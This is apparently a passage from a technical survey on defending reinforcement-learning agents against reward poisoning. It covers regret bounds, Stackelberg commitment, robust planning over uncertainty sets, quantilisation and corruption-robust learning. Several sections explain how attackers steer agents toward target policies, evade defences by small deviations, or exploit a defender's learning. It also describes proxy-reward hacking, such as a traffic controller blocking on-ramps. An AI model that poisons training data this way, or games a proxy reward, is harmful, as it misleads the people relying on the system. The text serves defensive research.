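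Their result for rounds under attack follows from this one, because an adaptive attacker may choose never to attack. The argument depends on the true rewards changing unpredictably. If they stayed the same, an agent could eventually learn the best policy from its scores alone.

Another kind of defender uses the poisoned rewards as well as past results but doesn't know the form of the attack. The example has three actions, whose true rewards are either (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) or (0.5, 0.3, 0.7) with equal probability. The attacker has a separate method for each case, and both methods produce the same table, (0.5, 0.7, 0.3). A defender who knows which method the attacker used can work out the true rewards and earn 0.7. Without that knowledge, it can do no better than always take the first action, which earns 0.6 on average, so its regret is $0.1\,T$. (Nika and colleagues consider a defender who picks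 the first or third action at random. Its regret is $0.15\,T$, although they print $0.55\,T$, which is its total score.)

The benchmark in this example is given the attacker's method in every round, so the example proves that this knowledge is valuable. A real defender would rarely have it.

An agent that trusts the rewards it observes has no regret if nobody attacks. Under attack, it follows the attacker's target policy, and its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds whenever some fixed parameter would have done better on average.

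### Simulations

Nika and colleagues tested both algorithms in the one-state example, Navigation and grid world. Both sides could choose from 20 margins between 0 and 0.95. The attacker tried to minimize the distance between the agent's policy and the target policy, plus 0.01 times the Euclidean size of the change in rewards, so the size of the change mattered little. For the adversarial tests, they built a set of reward tables, each making a different neighbour of the original best policy optimal.

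In Navigation they compared Exp3-DARP with three alternatives over 10,000 rounds, averaging five runs:

- no defence;
- a fixed assumed margin of 0.5;
- "naive Exp3", which ignores the poisoned rewards and treats each of the $2^9=512$ deterministic policies as an arm.

Regret grew linearly without a defence and with the fixed margin. It began to level off much sooner with Exp3-DARP than with naive Exp3, which took very long to reach that point. The theory predicts a large difference, since $\sqrt{TD\ln D}$ is 5,651 for 512 arms and 774 for 20. Nika and colleagues didn't try naive Exp3 in grid world, which has about 69 billion deterministic policies. They also left it out of the one-state example, where having only seven arms would have given it an advantage.

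The fixed margin of 0.5 is a weak baseline because the attacker can choose any of the nine larger values. In the one-state example, a fixed margin of 0.95 would probably have done about as well as learning.

With random rewards, OMDUCB-DARP settled on a good strategy in fewer than 100 rounds in Navigation and in about 30 in grid world. Nika and colleagues attribute this speed partly to the stronger feedback.

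### If the score is false or the attack changes form

Exp3-DARP needs a true score after every round, from a source the attacker can't reach. For example, a company might plan from daily click data, which outsiders can manipulate, and then check the results against audited revenue. If the attacker can alter the score too, they can also target the learning algorithm itself.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) describes an attacker who can make any bandit algorithm choose a particular arm in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The attacker doesn't need to know the true average rewards, because it can estimate them while the algorithm runs. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) shows that algorithms built for adversarial rewards, such as Exp3, can also be attacked, with the total change to the rewards growing more slowly than the number of rounds. An attacker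 could use this method to lead the defender to assume a margin of zero, and then poison the rewards as if there were no defence.

Changing the form of the attack weakens the guarantee less. The regret bound for Exp3-DARP holds for any attack, but only relative to the parameters on the defender's list. If the attacker doesn't minimise Euclidean cost, all of these parameters may lead to poor policies, and the defender learns only which one is least bad.

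The defender can reduce this risk with a more varied list of arms. It could add the fallback policy that never takes the target's actions and a trusted policy from before the attacks. Adding these two arms to a list of 20 raises the regret bound by only about 6%. The defender could also add arms that assume other cost functions.

### Regret when the attacker reacts

A defender can have low regret and still suffer a large loss. Regret compares the defender's results with those a fixed parameter would have achieved against the attacks that took place. But if the defender had used that parameter throughout, the attacker might have behaved differently.

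Suppose the one-state example repeats in every round, with the same true rewards and an attack margin of 1. (Dividing all rewards by 10 would bring them into the required range without changing the argument.) The defender can guard, by assuming a margin of 2, or trust the rewards, by assuming 0.5. Its true scores are:

| | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Guard | 9.5 | 7.33 |
| Trust | 10 | 3 |

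Suppose also that the attacker strikes only if the defender trusted the rewards in the previous round. A defender who always guards is then never attacked and earns 9.5 per round. Its regret still grows linearly, because trusting the rewards would have earned 10 in each of those rounds. A defender using a low-regret algorithm will therefore start to trust the rewards, which brings the attacks back. If it trusts them in a random 10.3% of rounds, it earns 9.28 per round on average. Its regret is zero, because always trusting or always guarding would also have earned 9.28 against the same attacks. But if it had always guarded, the attacker would not have struck, and it would have earned 0.22 more per round.

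Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) described this problem in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* and proposed another measure, policy regret. It compares what the learner earned with what a fixed choice would have earned if the adversary had reacted to that choice from the start. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. In their proof, the adversary punishes the learner forever for its first action, so later learning can't help.

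If the adversary remembers only the last $m$ rounds, the learner can hold each choice for a block of $\tau$ rounds and update only on the block's average score. The adversary's memory of earlier choices then affects only the first $m$ rounds of each block. For an algorithm with ordinary regret $R(\cdot)$, the policy regret is at most

$$\tau\,R(T/\tau)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau .$$

For Exp3, a block length of order $T^{1/3}$ gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. With 10,000 rounds, each block would last about 22 rounds. Exp3-DARP could use blocks in the same way against a forgetful attacker. But this would not cover the attackers in Nika and colleagues' game, who use algorithms such as Hedge that base their choices on all past rounds.

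*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) achieves policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ in a much broader class of games and proves that no algorithm can improve on that order. The result allows an adversary whose memory fades geometrically, but it requires the adversary's behaviour to vary smoothly with the learner's policy. An attacker who does not attack until it becomes profitable, and then attacks every time, violates this condition.

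### When the attacker sees the defence first

In the repeated game, both sides choose at the same time. Nika and colleagues suggest, as future work, a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to its parameter first and the attacker then picks the best response. This version still appears to be unsolved for an agent that sees only poisoned rewards, but related work gives some idea of what a solution would need.

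A leader can benefit from committing to a random choice. In the table above, suppose the attacker knows how often the defender guards but not what it will do this round. Suppose also that the attacker's payoff from an attack is 12 times the probability that the agent takes $a_4$, minus 6.2, the Euclidean size of the change. That probability is 1 if the defender trusts the rewards and 1/3 if it guards. Attacking therefore has a positive payoff if the defender always trusts the rewards, but guarding about 73% of the time reduces that payoff to zero. If the attacker then stays away, the defender earns 9.64 on average, more than the 9.5 from always guarding.

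At exactly this frequency, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and staying away. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour, and a weak one assumes the opposite. A cautious defender would guard slightly more often to avoid the tie.

*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) explains that linear programming finds the best commitment in polynomial time if both sides have finitely many options and the leader knows the follower's payoffs. The defender here can't do that calculation because the attacker's payoffs depend on the true rewards, which the defender can't see, and on how much the attacker values the target policy, which is private.

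One response is to plan with beliefs about several types of attacker. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (2024) does this for federated learning, where many devices jointly train a model and some send poisoned updates. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) applies the same idea to power systems and proves that an equilibrium exists, though there may be several. Neither paper considers an agent that plans from altered rewards.

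The defender could also learn over time what to commit to, but a patient attacker can exploit that learning. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (2019) studies attackers who deliberately give misleading responses while a defender is learning. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the deceiver is the leader, who makes one action very rewarding until the follower has learned to choose it, then switches to a strategy that exploits the habit. A reward poisoner could similarly stay quiet until the defender trusts the rewards. Exp3-DARP has some protection because its regret bound also covers sequences that begin with a quiet period, so it falls at most order $\sqrt T$ behind a defender who guarded throughout those same rounds.

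*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a general leader-follower theory. The attacker interferes while the agent acts, and may alter the state or the agent's observations, actions or rewards, within a fixed set of feasible changes. Once the agent's policy is fixed, finding the best attack is an ordinary planning problem. The agent looks for the policy that scores highest against the attacker's best response, assuming the attacker breaks ties against the agent.

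This defence problem is NP-hard if the attacker can falsify observations. If it can't, and the environment is fully observable with a finite horizon and finitely many possible rewards, the agent can solve the problem in polynomial time by working backwards from the last step. The agent doesn't need to randomise, because this attacker sees each action before responding.

In one test, an agent crossed a 10-by-10 grid with lava while an attacker controlled two corners. The best route without interference was worth 3, but attacks on the agent's actions reduced its value to −160. The defence found a route between the two corners that was still worth 3.

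For reward attacks, however, McMahan and colleagues count the altered rewards as the agent's payoff. Their guarantee therefore concerns the rewards the agent receives, whereas the defender here wants a high score under the true ones. They also object that Banihashem and colleagues unrealistically assume that the agent knows the attacker's exact algorithm. (Their further claim that the defence can't be computed efficiently is wrong for Euclidean cost, where one linear program is enough.)

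The objection about the attacker's algorithm matters most when the attacker moves second. An attacker who knows the agent will defend itself has no reason to compute the least-cost attack on an undefended agent. In the one-state example, the attacker could deliberately lower $a_7$ to 6.99, which would have the same effect as the recording error considered earlier. The defence would miss a tied pair and earn 6.5 instead of 7.33, while the cost of the attack would rise by only 0.003.

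## Planning when only the range or size of the change is known

An attacker can evade the defence by departing slightly from the smallest change that achieves their goal. A more cautious defender assumes only that the true rewards lie within some distance of the poisoned ones. Researchers call the set of rewards that remain possible an uncertainty set. Because the defender no longer derives this set from the attacker's goal, they need another source for the distance limit, and the guarantee is usually weaker.

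### Planning over a list of possible rewards

In the simplest case, the defender has a finite list of reward tables, one of which is true. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considers a robot that has to cross a room while hidden sensors watch parts of it. Each placement of the sensors gives a different table of costs. The robot knows all the possible placements but can't detect the sensors on the way.

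With rewards $R_1,\dots,R_k$ in place of costs, the best worst-case policy again comes from a linear program:

$$\max_{\psi\ge0,\,z}\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle\psi,R_i\rangle\ge z\ \text{ for every } i,\quad \psi\ \text{satisfies the flow constraints.}$$

Suppose the defender in the one-state example thinks the rewards of $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$ are either 7, 8 and 7, as observed, or 10, 3 and 9. Choosing $a_1$ with probability 5/8 and $a_4$ with probability 3/8 then earns 7.375 in both cases, and no policy guarantees more.

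The list can be very long, since two sensors and 100 possible locations give 4,950 cost tables. To avoid solving over the whole list, McMahan, Gordon and Blum start with a few policies and a few tables, solve that small game, and add each side's best response to the other's solution. They repeat this until neither side has a better response. The robot's best response can be found with fast, ordinary planning methods. In their path-planning problem, the whole method was at least ten times as fast as solving the full linear program.

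*Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch et al., 2025) uses a similar idea to train language models on human preferences. It optimises against a family of reward models that probably includes at least one reasonable approximation of the true preferences. This made the trained model more robust when the preference data came from a different distribution.

### Minimax regret

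Max-min planning ignores whether another policy could have done better under the same rewards. Minimax regret takes this into account by minimising the largest possible suboptimality gap, or regret. For an uncertainty set $\mathcal R$, the defender solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{R\in\mathcal R}\ \Big(\max_{\pi'}\langle\psi^{\pi'},R\rangle-\langle\psi^{\pi},R\rangle\Big).$$

The table compares the two criteria when the true rewards are either 10, 3 and 9 or 7, 8 and 7. All three policies use only $a_1$ and $a_4$.

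| Policy | Probability of $a_1$ | Score under 10, 3, 9 | Score under 7, 8, 7 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the rewards | 0 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Max-min | 0.625 | 7.375 | 7.375 | 2.625 |
| Minimax regret | 0.875 | 9.125 | 7.125 | 0.875 |

Minimax regret lowers the guaranteed score by 0.25 but raises the score by 1.75 if there was an attack. Minimax regret needs a bounded set, because every policy's regret was unbounded over the plausible set of a least-cost attack.

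It is also harder to compute. When the set of possible rewards is defined by linear inequalities, such as a range for each reward, the problem is NP-hard. For such sets, Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, reduced the work by comparing the agent only with "nondominated" policies, which are optimal for at least one possible reward function. Their algorithm finds these policies by changing one action of a known policy at a time and searching for possible rewards under which the changed policy beats all those found so far.

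The number of nondominated policies depends mainly on how many independent parameters the rewards have. In environments with 64 states, the algorithm found about two policies in one second with two parameters, and about 6,100 policies in 22 hours with eight. A poisoned table has an independent entry for every state-action pair, so a defender would have to approximate. Regan and Boutilier found that a small subset of the nondominated policies often gives nearly the same regret.

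### A limit on the total size of the change

A defender may have no list of candidate rewards but still know roughly how much an attacker could change. Suppose the Euclidean length of the change is at most a budget $B$, and write the true rewards as $\hat R+\Delta$. A policy's true score is

$$\langle\psi^\pi,\hat R\rangle+\langle\psi^\pi,\Delta\rangle .$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at least $-B\,\|\psi^\pi\|_2$. It takes exactly this value when the change points directly away from the occupancy measure, at $\Delta=-B\,\psi^\pi/\|\psi^\pi\|_2$. The worst-case score is therefore

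$$\min_{\|R-\hat R\|_2\le B}\langle\psi^\pi,R\rangle=\langle\psi^\pi,\hat R\rangle-B\,\|\psi^\pi\|_2 .$$

In the worst case, the true rewards fall furthest below the poisoned ones where the agent spends most of its time. An agent that spends all its time on one state-action pair has an occupancy measure of length 1 and can lose the whole budget. If it divides its time equally among 100 pairs, the length is 0.1 and it can lose only a tenth as much.

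With other norms, the penalty is $B$ times the dual norm of the occupancy measure, which is the largest value of $\langle\psi^\pi,\Delta\rangle$ over all changes of size 1. If $B$ bounds the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest entry of $\psi^\pi$. If $B$ bounds the largest absolute change, the dual norm is the sum of the entries, which is 1 for every policy. Every policy then has the same worst-case loss, so the naive policy remains optimal.

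The next table applies these formulas to $a_1$, $a_4$ and $a_7$, leaving out the other four actions. The three actions have poisoned rewards of 7, 8 and 7 and true rewards of 10, 3 and 9. Each budget equals the actual size of the change.

| What the defender knows | Budget | Probabilities of $a_1$, $a_4$, $a_7$ | Certificate | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4.00 | 7.33 |
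| Euclidean length | $\sqrt{38}\approx6.16$ | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 3.81 | 6.92 |
| Largest single change | 5 | 0, 1, 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Least-cost Euclidean attack, margin 1 | none | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 7.33 | 7.33 |

A defender who knows only the exact Euclidean size of the attack can guarantee just 3.81, about half of what it could guarantee by knowing the attack's structure. In a one-state problem, the guaranteed value is the level to which an opponent with the same budget could lower every action's reward. Lowering 7, 8 and 7 to 3.81 takes changes of 3.19, 4.19 and 3.19, whose squares add up to 38, the square of the budget. An attacker making the smallest change that achieves its goal would never have turned 3.81, 3.81 and 3.81 into 7, 8 and 7, because that raises the rewards of two actions it wants the agent to reject, but a defender who knows only the budget can't rule this out.

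The best policy takes every action whose poisoned reward is above the certificate, each with probability proportional to how far its reward exceeds the certificate. If the other four actions all had poisoned rewards of 6, the agent would use all seven actions and spend 42% of its time on those four. This would raise the certificate to 4.36.

A limit on the largest change leads to a different policy under minimax regret. If each reward may be off by up to 5 in either direction, always taking $a_4$ can give a regret of up to 9, because $a_1$ could be worth 12 and $a_4$ only 3. Taking $a_4$ with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.3 each reduces the largest regret to 6.6. The max-min policy is the one that would be optimal if the altered rewards were true, so it provides no defence, while minimax regret still gives the agent some protection.

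With several states, the defender solves a convex program, maximizing the poisoned score minus the penalty under the flow constraints. In the two-state environment, the smallest attack has length $\sqrt6$. With that budget, this defence guarantees a true score of at least −0.02, while the defence that uses the attack's structure guarantees 1.58. The agent's true score is 1.20, still better than the target's 0.75.

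The result is more favourable against the clumsy attacker who changed a single reward by 6. Against this attacker, the defence based on least cost earned 1.58, but its certificate of 5.08 was false. With a budget of 6, the policy earns slightly less, 1.49, but its certificate of 1.03 is true. If the real change exceeds the budget, the score can fall below the certificate by at most the excess times $\|\psi^\pi\|_2$.

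### Reward-robust Markov decision processes

Research on reward-robust Markov decision processes studies this kind of planning without assuming an attacker. The rewards might be uncertain because a person estimated them or because a simulator differs from the real world. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) proves the formula above for balls in general $p$-norms, along with the formula for the worst-case rewards.

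Most earlier work gives each state its own budget, an assumption known as rectangularity. The opponent can then use the full budget in every state at once. With 100 states and a budget of $B$ in each, the total change can reach a Euclidean norm of $10B$, so the agent guards against much larger changes than it would under a single shared budget of $B$.

Rectangular sets are popular because standard dynamic programming can handle them by choosing the worst rewards separately for each state. Gadot and colleagues show that when states share a budget for reward changes, this method instead solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set containing the original set. That rectangular set can be far larger than the original.

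The formula also connects robustness with regularisation, the practice of subtracting a penalty from the objective to avoid extreme solutions. Many reinforcement learning methods reward an agent for choosing its actions more randomly. Gadot and colleagues show what each kind of uncertainty set implies:

- If every state-action pair has its own limit, the worst case lowers each reward by that limit, and the agent can plan on the lowered rewards as usual.
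- If every state has its own Euclidean budget, the penalty encourages the agent to spread its choices over the actions within each state.
- If there is one budget for the whole table, the penalty encourages the agent to spread its time over both states and actions.

Their method for the shared budget repeatedly estimates how often the agent visits each state-action pair, lowers the rewards of frequently visited pairs accordingly, and improves the policy. In a small environment with known transition probabilities, they drew 1,000 reward tables with correlated errors and measured the average return over the worst 5% of them. The shared budget gave better results than separate budgets and was less sensitive to the choice of budget.

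They also trained a simulated car and a four-legged robot on one reward function and tested them with penalty zones of different sizes. When the zone was very different from the one in training, the method outperformed both ordinary training and training on randomly varied rewards. Nobody chose these changes to mislead the agent, so the result is evidence of robustness to one kind of design error.

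A defender can accept a lower worst-case score in exchange for a higher score under the expected rewards. Xu and Mannor developed a method that computes every efficient compromise between the two. In the three-action example, always taking $a_4$ scores 8 under the poisoned rewards and 1.84 in the worst case, while the robust mixture scores 7.40 and 3.81. A defender who considers an attack unlikely could choose a policy in between.

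The distance between two reward functions can be large even when they rank all policies identically. For example, potential-based shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, and this changes every policy's score by the same amount. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes such differences before building the uncertainty set, and reports more effective robust learning as a result. This suits a designer who wants the best policy, but a defender who needs a guaranteed score still has to count these changes because they can lower it.

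*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends max-min planning to objectives that aren't weighted sums of the occupancy measure. Reward uncertainty is the special case where the objective is linear in both the occupancy measure and the unknown parameters.

### Combining a limit with the attack's structure

A defender can use both kinds of knowledge together. In the three-action example, an attack that achieves its goal with the smallest Euclidean change preserves the sum of the rewards. Knowing only this raises the guarantee from 3.81 to 7.33, because the equal mixture's score depends only on that sum.

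A limit on individual rewards can help if the attack may have been small. Suppose the defender knows the attack's structure and also knows that the true rewards of the runners-up, $a_1$ and $a_7$, can't exceed $7+c$. In the formula for the plausible set, the true rewards are $7+\alpha_1$, $8-\alpha_1-\alpha_7$ and $7+\alpha_7$, so neither multiplier can exceed $c$. If the agent takes $a_4$ with probability $x\ge1/3$ and divides the rest equally between $a_1$ and $a_7$, its worst-case score is

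$$7+x-c\,(3x-1).$$

This rises with $x$ if $c$ is below 1/3, so the agent should keep to the target's action, which guarantees $8-2c$. If $c$ is above 1/3, it falls with $x$, and the agent should mix the three actions equally, which guarantees 22/3.

Here the true reward of $a_1$ is 10, so any correct limit has $c\ge3$, and the defender mixes equally, as it would without the limit. A limit changes the policy only if it rules out all but very small attacks. The same is true of a Euclidean budget added to the known structure. The equal mixture is still best for every budget above 0.82, which is well below the real attack's length of 6.16.

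In larger environments, a limit on a tied pair's true reward becomes a limit $\bar\alpha_{s,a}$ on its multiplier, after division by the share of time that the neighbour spends in $s$. The defender then replaces the alignment constraints with a penalty and maximises

$$\langle\psi,\hat R\rangle-\sum_{\text{tied }(s,a)}\bar\alpha_{s,a}\,\max\{0,\,-\langle d_{s,a},\psi\rangle\}.$$

This is still a linear program if we introduce a variable for each maximum. Policies with a slightly negative alignment are no longer worthless, because their possible losses are finite.

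### A limit on how many rewards are false

A budget makes sense if large changes are harder to make than small ones. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that every reward is off by at most a small amount, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. The robot in the shower, for example, sees the maximum reward when the true one may be zero. They instead assume that at most $q$ states give false rewards, which may be wrong by any amount between 0 and 1.

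Without some such limit, Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem rules out a useful guarantee. Even with a limit, an agent that reasons carefully about the possible corruption can fail. They proved this for a Bayesian agent that maximises its expected true reward and can stay in any state. Once the agent has seen all the rewards, it settles on the state that looks best given its beliefs, but in some environment with the same observations, that state is corrupt and nearly worthless. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the average regret can reach 0.99 out of a possible 1, even if only two of them are.

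Their remedy is quantilisation, an idea from earlier work by Taylor. The agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. An error can ruin the result only if the agent picks a corrupt state.

The guarantee requires good states to be common. Everitt and colleagues assume that at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states have a true reward below $\delta$, for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $|S|$ states, at least $(1-\delta)|S|$ then qualify, and at most $q$ of these are corrupt. The average true reward is therefore at least

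$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,|S|}\right).$$

A low threshold admits poor states, while a high one leaves so few candidates that the corrupt ones make up a large share. The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$, which limits the average regret to

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2 .$$

If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is 0.97, at least 32 states qualify, and the regret is at most 0.06. This bound rises to 0.53 if a tenth of the states are corrupt and to 0.75 if a quarter are.

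Other ways of randomising may not help. Suppose 99 of 100 actions lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1, and the other one leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses each state with probability 1/2.

Quantilisation is closely related to planning with a budget. In a one-state problem with a limit on the sum of absolute changes, the max-min policy also chooses uniformly among the best-looking actions, and a larger budget enlarges the group. With several states, the agent needs policies that collect their rewards in different places, because many good-looking policies may all depend on the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues define a general version that ensures this, but they say it is impractical because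 it has to evaluate every stationary policy.

A least-cost attacker easily exceeds the limit on false rewards. In the one-state example, it changes three of the seven rewards. Quantilisation is better suited to broken sensors and isolated errors.

Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent can solve the problem if it can learn about a state's reward from other states. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other information to check a faulty sensor against. If more than $2q$ states provide information about each reward and at most $q$ of them are corrupt, a majority vote always gives the true value. For example, a robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. Against a deliberate attacker, these reports would have to come from sources that the attacker can't alter all at once.

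### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers often write a reward function that works well for ordinary behaviour and fails for behaviour they didn't imagine. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a traffic controller rewarded for high average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But the controller learns to block the on-ramps, so that cars on the highway move freely while the others wait indefinitely. The error in the reward is huge in situations that almost never occur in normal traffic, so neither a small budget nor a small limit on each reward would cover it.

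Laidlaw and colleagues introduced the assumption behind the guarantee by Liu and colleagues, that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation $r>0$ on the state-action pairs that a reference policy visits. Let $g$ again be a policy's gain in proxy score over the reference policy, and let

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\big(\psi^\pi(s,a)-\psi^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\psi^{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

measure how far the policy departs from it. In the same standardised units as before, the gain in true score is at least

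$$\frac1r\Big(g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big),$$

provided that the policy never uses a pair that the reference policy avoids.

The proof splits the proxy into $r$ times the true reward and $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder uncorrelated with it. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder itself can add at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ to the policy's gain. The rest of the gain must come from the true reward. The penalty plays the same role as the norm in the budget formula, but it draws the agent towards the reference policy rather than an even spread of time.

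If the floor is negative, the agent can keep the reference policy and lose nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that penalising differences in action probabilities, the usual practice in training language models, can't give such a floor in general. A small change in how the agent acts in one state can lead it to very different states later. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step let glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

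Penalties based on both quantities were tested in five environments. The table shows median true rewards over five training runs. "KL" is the divergence that language-model training normally uses. The language model gives a single response, so the two types of penalty are the same in that environment. A larger reward model stands in for the language model's true reward.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Tomato watering |
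|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, $\chi^2$ penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than its reference policy. The occupancy penalty achieved more than 80% of the possible improvement in the traffic and glucose simulations but only 11% in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns. For each method, these results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who can't observe the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way.

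Liu and colleagues improved the floor by splitting the true reward instead of the proxy. For the earlier example with $r=0.8$, $g=0.5$ and $\chi^2=0.29$, they guarantee an improvement of 0.28, compared with 0.22 from Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. Liu and colleagues' floor is the exact minimum over all rewards with the given correlation, so no valid floor based on the same information can be higher.

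Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise this minimum in the same five kinds of environment. These policies had higher worst-case scores than those trained with the original penalty, and their true scores remained competitive. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, they also drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several correlation levels. Their general method had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of these levels.

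A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration. The assumption narrows the set of possible rewards and shows which features the agent is most vulnerable to. This version did best when the assumption was right, but its advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training, while the general method lost little.

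Part of the improvement came from better estimates of how the agent's occupancy measure differs from the reference policy's. The original method also became more robust when Liu and colleagues gave the network that makes these estimates more training. Their worst-case scores leave out trajectories that contain state-action pairs the reference policy never visits. The correlation doesn't limit the rewards on those pairs, so a policy that visits any of them has no guaranteed minimum return. Liu and colleagues report the time spent on these pairs separately.

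Relying on the correlation is risky when defending against poisoning. A designer can estimate it from a sample of behaviour whose true value is known, but a targeted attacker can reverse it. In the three-action example, the poisoned rewards are 7, 8 and 7 and the true rewards are 10, 3 and 9, so their correlation is −0.99 under a reference policy that takes each action equally often.

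## Learning from poisoned reward data without a model of the environment

The max-min defence needs exact transition probabilities and a complete table of poisoned rewards, and most agents have neither. They learn from samples, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An attacker may have altered some of these samples, and the agents don't know which.

Methods for this problem drop the assumption about the attacker's goal and instead assume a limit on how much of the data is corrupt. The attacker may change anything within that limit, usually including the recorded transitions. Unlike the certificate of Banihashem and colleagues, most of the guarantees bound the suboptimality gap.

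However, such a limit rules out the attacker of the earlier sections. That attacker rewrites the reward table, which corrupts every record of the altered state-action pairs. In the four-state chain, an agent that follows the target policy spends 79% of its time going right in $s_3$, where the reward is false. At least 79% of its records would therefore be corrupt, far more than any of the methods below can tolerate.

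### A limited number of corrupted episodes

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) studies an agent that learns over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each, or $T=KH$ steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. In $C$ of the episodes, the attacker chooses the rewards and transitions. The agent knows neither $C$ nor which episodes are corrupt. Before each episode, the attacker sees the probability that the agent will pick each policy, but not which one the agent picks.

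Two standard ways of learning fail here. An optimistic agent takes the action with the highest plausible value, so a few corrupted episodes at the start can make it abandon the best action before it has much data. An agent that eliminates bad actions and picks at random among the rest is harder to mislead and works well when there is only one state. Over many steps, though, random choices almost never produce the one good sequence of actions. With two actions at each step, an agent that needs 20 correct choices in a row succeeds about once in a million episodes.

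Lykouris and colleagues combine the two ideas in an algorithm called SUPERVISED.C:

1. About $\log_2 T$ learners run side by side. Learner $\ell$ keeps at most about one episode in $2^\ell$ as its own data. With 100 corrupted episodes, learner 7 expects to keep fewer than one of them.
2. Before each episode, every learner computes upper and lower limits for the Q-value of each action. It does this once from its own data and once from everyone's data, where it widens the limits to allow for $2^\ell$ corrupted episodes, and then uses the tighter limits.
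3. Starting with the highest-numbered learner, each one drops the actions whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit. It passes the remaining actions down to the next learner, which may choose only from these. Each learner recommends the action with the highest upper limit.
4. Learner 1 usually controls the start of the episode. At every step there is a small chance that a higher-numbered learner takes over, and control never moves back down. The last learner in control keeps the episode's data.

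The low-numbered learners have the most data and learn fastest. The high-numbered learners encounter little corruption and correct the faster learners' mistakes. The handovers in step 4 are necessary because a cautious learner can correct a faster one only in states it has data about. If the cautious learner always followed its own policy from the start, it might never reach the states where the faster learner makes mistakes.

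With high probability, the total regret is at most

$$(C+1)\Big(\sqrt{|S||A|T}+|S||A|\,(C+|S|)\Big),$$

up to logarithmic factors and powers of $H$. If some actions are clearly better than others, a term that grows only with the logarithm of $T$ can replace the square root. The bound concerns the true return, because the proof adds up how far each episode's policy falls short of the best one in the uncorrupted environment. If $C$ stays fixed, the average shortfall per step shrinks to zero.

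The bound guarantees nothing once $C$ reaches about $\sqrt T$, and it is very loose even for tiny problems. An environment the size of Navigation has nine states and two actions. With ten-step episodes, only one of them corrupted, the full bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the agent has taken more than $10^{12}$ steps, even if the unspecified constant factor is set to 1. Most of this looseness comes from the powers of $H$, which Lykouris and colleagues didn't try to optimise.

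*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) gives an algorithm whose regret bound adds a term for corruption, instead of multiplying the main term by it as earlier work did. Lykouris and colleagues note that this later method is computationally inefficient.

The guarantee also depends on whether the attacker moves before or after the learner. In the setting of Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, the attacker alters a reward after seeing the action. SUPERVISED.C is a no-regret learner, so in an attackable environment this attacker can steer it while altering a vanishing share of the episodes. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, an attacker would have to corrupt nearly every episode to get the same effect, because it must choose which episodes to corrupt before seeing the learner's actions.

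### When a fixed share of the episodes is corrupt

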